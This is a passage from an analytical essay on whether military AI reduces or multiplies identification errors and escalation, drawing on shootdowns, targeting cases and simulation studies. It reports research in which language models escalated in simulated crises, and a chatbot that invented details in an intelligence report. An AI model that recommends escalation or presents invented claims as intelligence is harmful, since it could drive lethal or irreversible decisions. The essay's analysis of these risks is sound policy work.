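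The Gettysburg's display was missing the friendly replies, so a faster program could not have used them. It might still have prevented the second launch by spotting the friendly symbols that the strike group's lawyer noticed and blocking further launches before anyone objected. This is the only one of the three shootdowns in which a quicker reaction to the same evidence would clearly have helped.

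### The case for fewer errors

The most direct benefit of AI is better identification. Agahi argues that analysts may struggle in a crisis to keep up with the growing volume of satellite, radar and other data, and that AI could process it more efficiently. Developers have many recordings of common objects such as airliners and friendly jets, so software will probably identify these better than a tired crew.

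The advantage is less certain in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that data from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's wars. People can also lack relevant experience. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had never been in combat before. But a crew knows when it is in an unfamiliar situation, while software may give an answer with the same confidence as usual.

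Even when software identifies an object correctly, people can misjudge what it is doing. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin give an example in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. They imagine that AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and that a worried official interprets the movement as a possible threat. A better detector would not help that official. Dennis Phua similarly distinguishes warning from interpretation in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft, but several explanations of Beijing's purpose remained plausible. Software can flag such movements within seconds,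 but judging intentions is much harder to speed up.

Software does not get tired or frightened, which might have mattered on both the Gettysburg and the Vincennes. However, the people who supervise it still get tired, and the organisation's habits remain. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer whose article Georgia Tech (2026) republished, argues that AI can amplify an organisation's biases. He thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. A fault in a shared program can also affect every ship that runs it on the same day, whereas tired crews tend to make different mistakes on different ships.

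Sensor fusion has had some successes. Admiral Bradley of US Special Operations Command said closely synchronised intelligence made possible the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot behind enemy lines in April 2026, according to Defense One. An intelligence official told the same outlet that operators now receive a picture that combines dozens of data sources or more and updates every 15 minutes. A crew with a shared and current picture would have had a better chance of recognising the Super Hornets over the Red Sea, though one rescue is too little evidence to judge how often such a picture is wrong.

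Fusion makes errors rarer only if the sources can catch each other's mistakes. The same is true of two people, or two programs, that check a report:

P(both miss an error) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, 1% of errors get through both (10% × 10%). If both rely on the same AI product, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed. In the worst case, it misses all the same errors, and 10% get through. If it catches half of them, 5% get through. An organisation could therefore report that two reviewers had approved every target even though the second check caught almost no additional errors.

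Different offices are likely to share products because they often buy much the same software. A former senior US official told Lillis and Cohen that the government's internal AI tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Maven also partly checks its own work in its new review of the intelligence behind each target. The review may catch an old date on a record, because the date does not depend on Maven's earlier analysis. It is less likely to catch a building that Maven has misread. A second check is most useful when it uses different data, or when a person makes it before seeing the first result.

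Saved time may be the most valuable benefit of faster processing, because analysts could use it for every other safeguard. If software sorts a morning's intelligence in a minute, analysts have the rest of the morning to look for old imagery, missing notes and innocent explanations. But this reduces errors only if commanders let them use the time that way.

### The case for more errors

Many supporters of military AI want to use the time it saves to act sooner. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, says that in a future conflict the advantage will go to the side that "cues decisions at machine speed". The argument is sound for missiles in flight but poor for a fixed building. A commander who applies it to both will treat every check as a delay, as seems to have happened on the first day of the Iran war.

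Several sources told Lillis and Cohen that AI has also pushed analysts to produce and send out intelligence faster, and that young analysts are more likely to trust the tools uncritically. One said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". These are anonymous impressions, and older officials may tend to think badly of younger ones, but the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship did work this way.

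Some uses of AI do leave time for checking. Lin (2025) lists features that make a use less risky in a nuclear context, including low stakes, clear criteria for judging the output, time for human review, and a way to isolate the system if it fails. A peacetime search for outdated target records meets all these conditions. The report on the Chinese ship was a worse use for AI because the stakes were high and nobody had set a standard for judging the chatbot's answer.

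AI also lets armed forces make many more identifications, so the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls:

- Without AI, staff make 100 identifications and get 10% wrong, which is 10 errors.
- With AI, they make 1,000 and get 5% wrong, which is 50 errors.

Suppose AI processing raises the number of identifications per day from 100 to 1,000 and halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. The number of errors still rises from 10 to 50. To keep it at 10, the error rate would have to fall to 1%. Human reviewers also have less time for each identification. Ten people working an eight-hour day can spend 48 minutes on each of 100 identifications, but less than five minutes on each of 1,000.

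The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine (cited by Keating) reported that early in the Gaza war, military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

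The number of mistaken strikes depends on both the error rate and how many strikes commanders approve. If a war requires a fixed number of strikes, using AI to halve the error rate halves the number of mistakes, and finding the targets sooner may end the war sooner. But if AI lets staff produce ten times as many targets, commanders may approve targets that they would never have reached by hand, and any mistakes among those add to the total.

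The argument about volume hardly applies to air defence. AI does not increase the number of aircraft that approach a ship, so halving the error rate would halve the number of errors, as long as the crew did not become less careful. AI therefore seems likely to reduce identification errors on ships with working sensors. In targeting and intelligence reporting, it could easily increase the total number of errors unless commanders limit the number of targets or add staff to check them. The Pentagon is concentrating on this second kind of work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that its focus is on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat".

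Polished reports add to the danger because they hide doubt. The report on the Chinese ship was probably not unique, since one of CNN's sources said that AI tools had invented things elsewhere in the intelligence community. According to an abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), one study found strong evidence of aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, especially when a strike could cause many civilian casualties. It also found that explanations led people to evaluate the algorithm's advice more thoughtfully. Such scepticism might protect readers, but only if they know that an algorithm was involved, and those who prepared to board the ship apparently did not.

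Software could also make doubt more visible, for example by marking each claim in a report as established, inferred or guessed.

Unlike the other dangers, enemy deception is not known to have played a part in any of the eight errors. But Lindsay notes that Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, an automated American system that gathered intelligence in a central computer to direct air strikes on supply lines. AI makes deception easier to carry out. A US military official told Defense One that "AI has made deception scalable" and predicted that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. According to AI Frontiers, China has used wargames to practise ways to "break intelligence", with each side using AI to try to distort what the other's AI detects.

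If American analysts use close copies of commercial models, an enemy could buy the commercial version and test forged shipping documents on it until one produced the answer the enemy wanted. The enemy could not test forgeries this way on a human analyst it did not know. AI can also help the defender, for example by comparing a document with many other records that the enemy would have to forge. This works only if those records are harder for the enemy to reach, and Bradley expects hostile AI agents to try to get into the databases that hold them.

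Deception can also make people reject true information. A crew that has seen several convincing fakes may dismiss a real warning. A government can also dismiss real evidence of its own mistake as fake, as President Trump came close to doing over the missile fragments at Minab.

### Why the shootdowns did not widen a war

More identification errors would not necessarily lead to more wars. None of the shootdowns led to a wider war, though for different reasons. Iran was losing its war with Iraq in 1988 and could not easily fight the United States as well. The missiles that hit PS752 destroyed nothing American, so the United States had nothing to retaliate for. The Gettysburg fired at its own side, so no foreign government had a reason to respond.

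The more informative cases are those in which a state killed people from a rival country or a rival's ally. Besides Iran Air 655, they include the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American bombers struck in 1999 because of an intelligence mistake. None of these led to war, but three cases are too few to show that such errors rarely do. Even if each error had a 63% chance of causing a war, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the three did (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The real chance of war is surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes from the wider history of restraint between hostile states, and these three cases add little to it.

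Restraint also depends on who is in power. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* warns that authoritarian leaders are freer to let their own psychology influence their decisions, and that AI and hypersonic missiles add to misperception and time pressure. A government's restraint in 1988 or 1999 is weak evidence of what another leader would do with less time.

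### A record that only survivors can study

The danger of the false missile alarms is harder to judge from the historical record. If one of them had led to a full nuclear war, few historians might be left to study it, so anyone who looks back will find that the alarms ended harmlessly, however dangerous each one was.

If each of five serious alarms had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would get through all five about 95% of the time. At 10% each, it would get through about 59% of the time. In either case, people in the surviving worlds would see five alarms and no war. Even if survival counts as evidence for the lower risk, as some would argue, it favours 1% over 10% by only about 1.6 to 1. Details such as how many steps remained before a launch and how many people had already rejected the warning are more useful than the outcome.

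This problem hardly affects the shootdowns, because a conventional war would leave plenty of people to write about it. But the record of conventional errors has other gaps. People remember an error that helps start a war as part of that war. The false report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, for example, usually appears in histories of the Vietnam War, not in lists of misread sensors. Governments can also keep errors secret if nothing follows from them, as the Soviet Union did with the 1983 alarm. The published record therefore includes too few of both the worst and the most harmless conventional errors, and nobody knows which gap is larger.

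### How an error becomes an escalation

An opponent can see what a state does but not why. Kenneth Payne of King's College London included this problem in a simulation of nuclear crises between AI models. With a small probability, the rules replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model learned that it was an accident. According to the title of a forum post about the results, strategic nuclear war is "twice as likely to occur by accident" as by AI decisions. That ratio depends on how often the rules caused accidents and how severe they were, so it is no evidence of the real frequency. But the set-up is realistic. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have seen the boarding but not the chatbot's mistake.

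AI could also lead states to take more precautions. Phua points out that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it, because a limited precaution often seems safer than doing nothing. But an opponent may see a precaution such as extra surveillance as preparation for an attack and respond in turn, so that each side is partly reacting to responses its own measures provoked. This can happen even if the original warning was accurate. If AI produces more warnings and produces them earlier, leaders will have more occasions to act before they understand what is happening.

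Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. When bomber crews started their engines in June 1980, the step was reversible, but Soviet observers might have seen it. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been visible and hard to undo. A rule requiring stronger evidence for visible or irreversible steps would have let the bomber crews prepare to leave their bases but held back the boarding party until someone had checked the report.

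Leaders may also ask AI what to do next. Researchers had previously found that five language models tended to escalate when they played countries in a simulated crisis. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with a small model that made decisions for eight countries over 14 days. Scores for actions ranged from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

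| Version of the model | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 6.37 | |
| Much less random output | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | −57% |

With the added instruction, nuclear actions dropped to zero, though all the versions still escalated to some extent by the end. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results do show that the tendency to escalate is easier to change than earlier work suggested. But if fewer than 50 extra words can halve the score, an official's choice of words can change it just as much, and an official who has already decided that an attack is coming may ask a very different question.

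Accurate information does not guarantee a good decision. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults chose between continuing a winnable ground war with Iran and ending it sooner, with no further American troop deaths, by a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, only 5.1% chose the larger one, but support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%.

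Slovic and Lin call the first result psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. They conclude that more accurate AI alone cannot make leaders give suffering its proper weight. The people surveyed had no responsibility for the outcome, so their answers may not predict what a president would do. The second result still matters for AI that drafts military options, because adding a worse option made a terrible one look more acceptable even though every figure was accurate.

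### How far a human decision prevents a flash war

Requiring a person to approve each attack would prevent a flash war between automated systems. This requirement seems fairly secure for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that this made it easy for Biden and Xi to rule out doing so.

The requirement is weaker in conventional combat. Aegis and Patriot already have automatic modes, and a ship facing many missiles at once may need such a mode to survive. Two fleets with these systems could exchange fire before either commander understood what had started the exchange. AI Frontiers also warns that opposing military AI systems may first meet in a real conflict, because no country will reveal its true capabilities beforehand.

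People can also escalate quickly without any automatic weapon. According to AI Frontiers, leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials suggested some of their most dangerous options in the early days, but had time to drop them. Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons.

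A human decision therefore slows escalation only if the person has the authority to wait and enough time to doubt the information. The missile operator near Tehran had orders to wait, but he fired after 43 seconds because he believed a cruise missile was coming.
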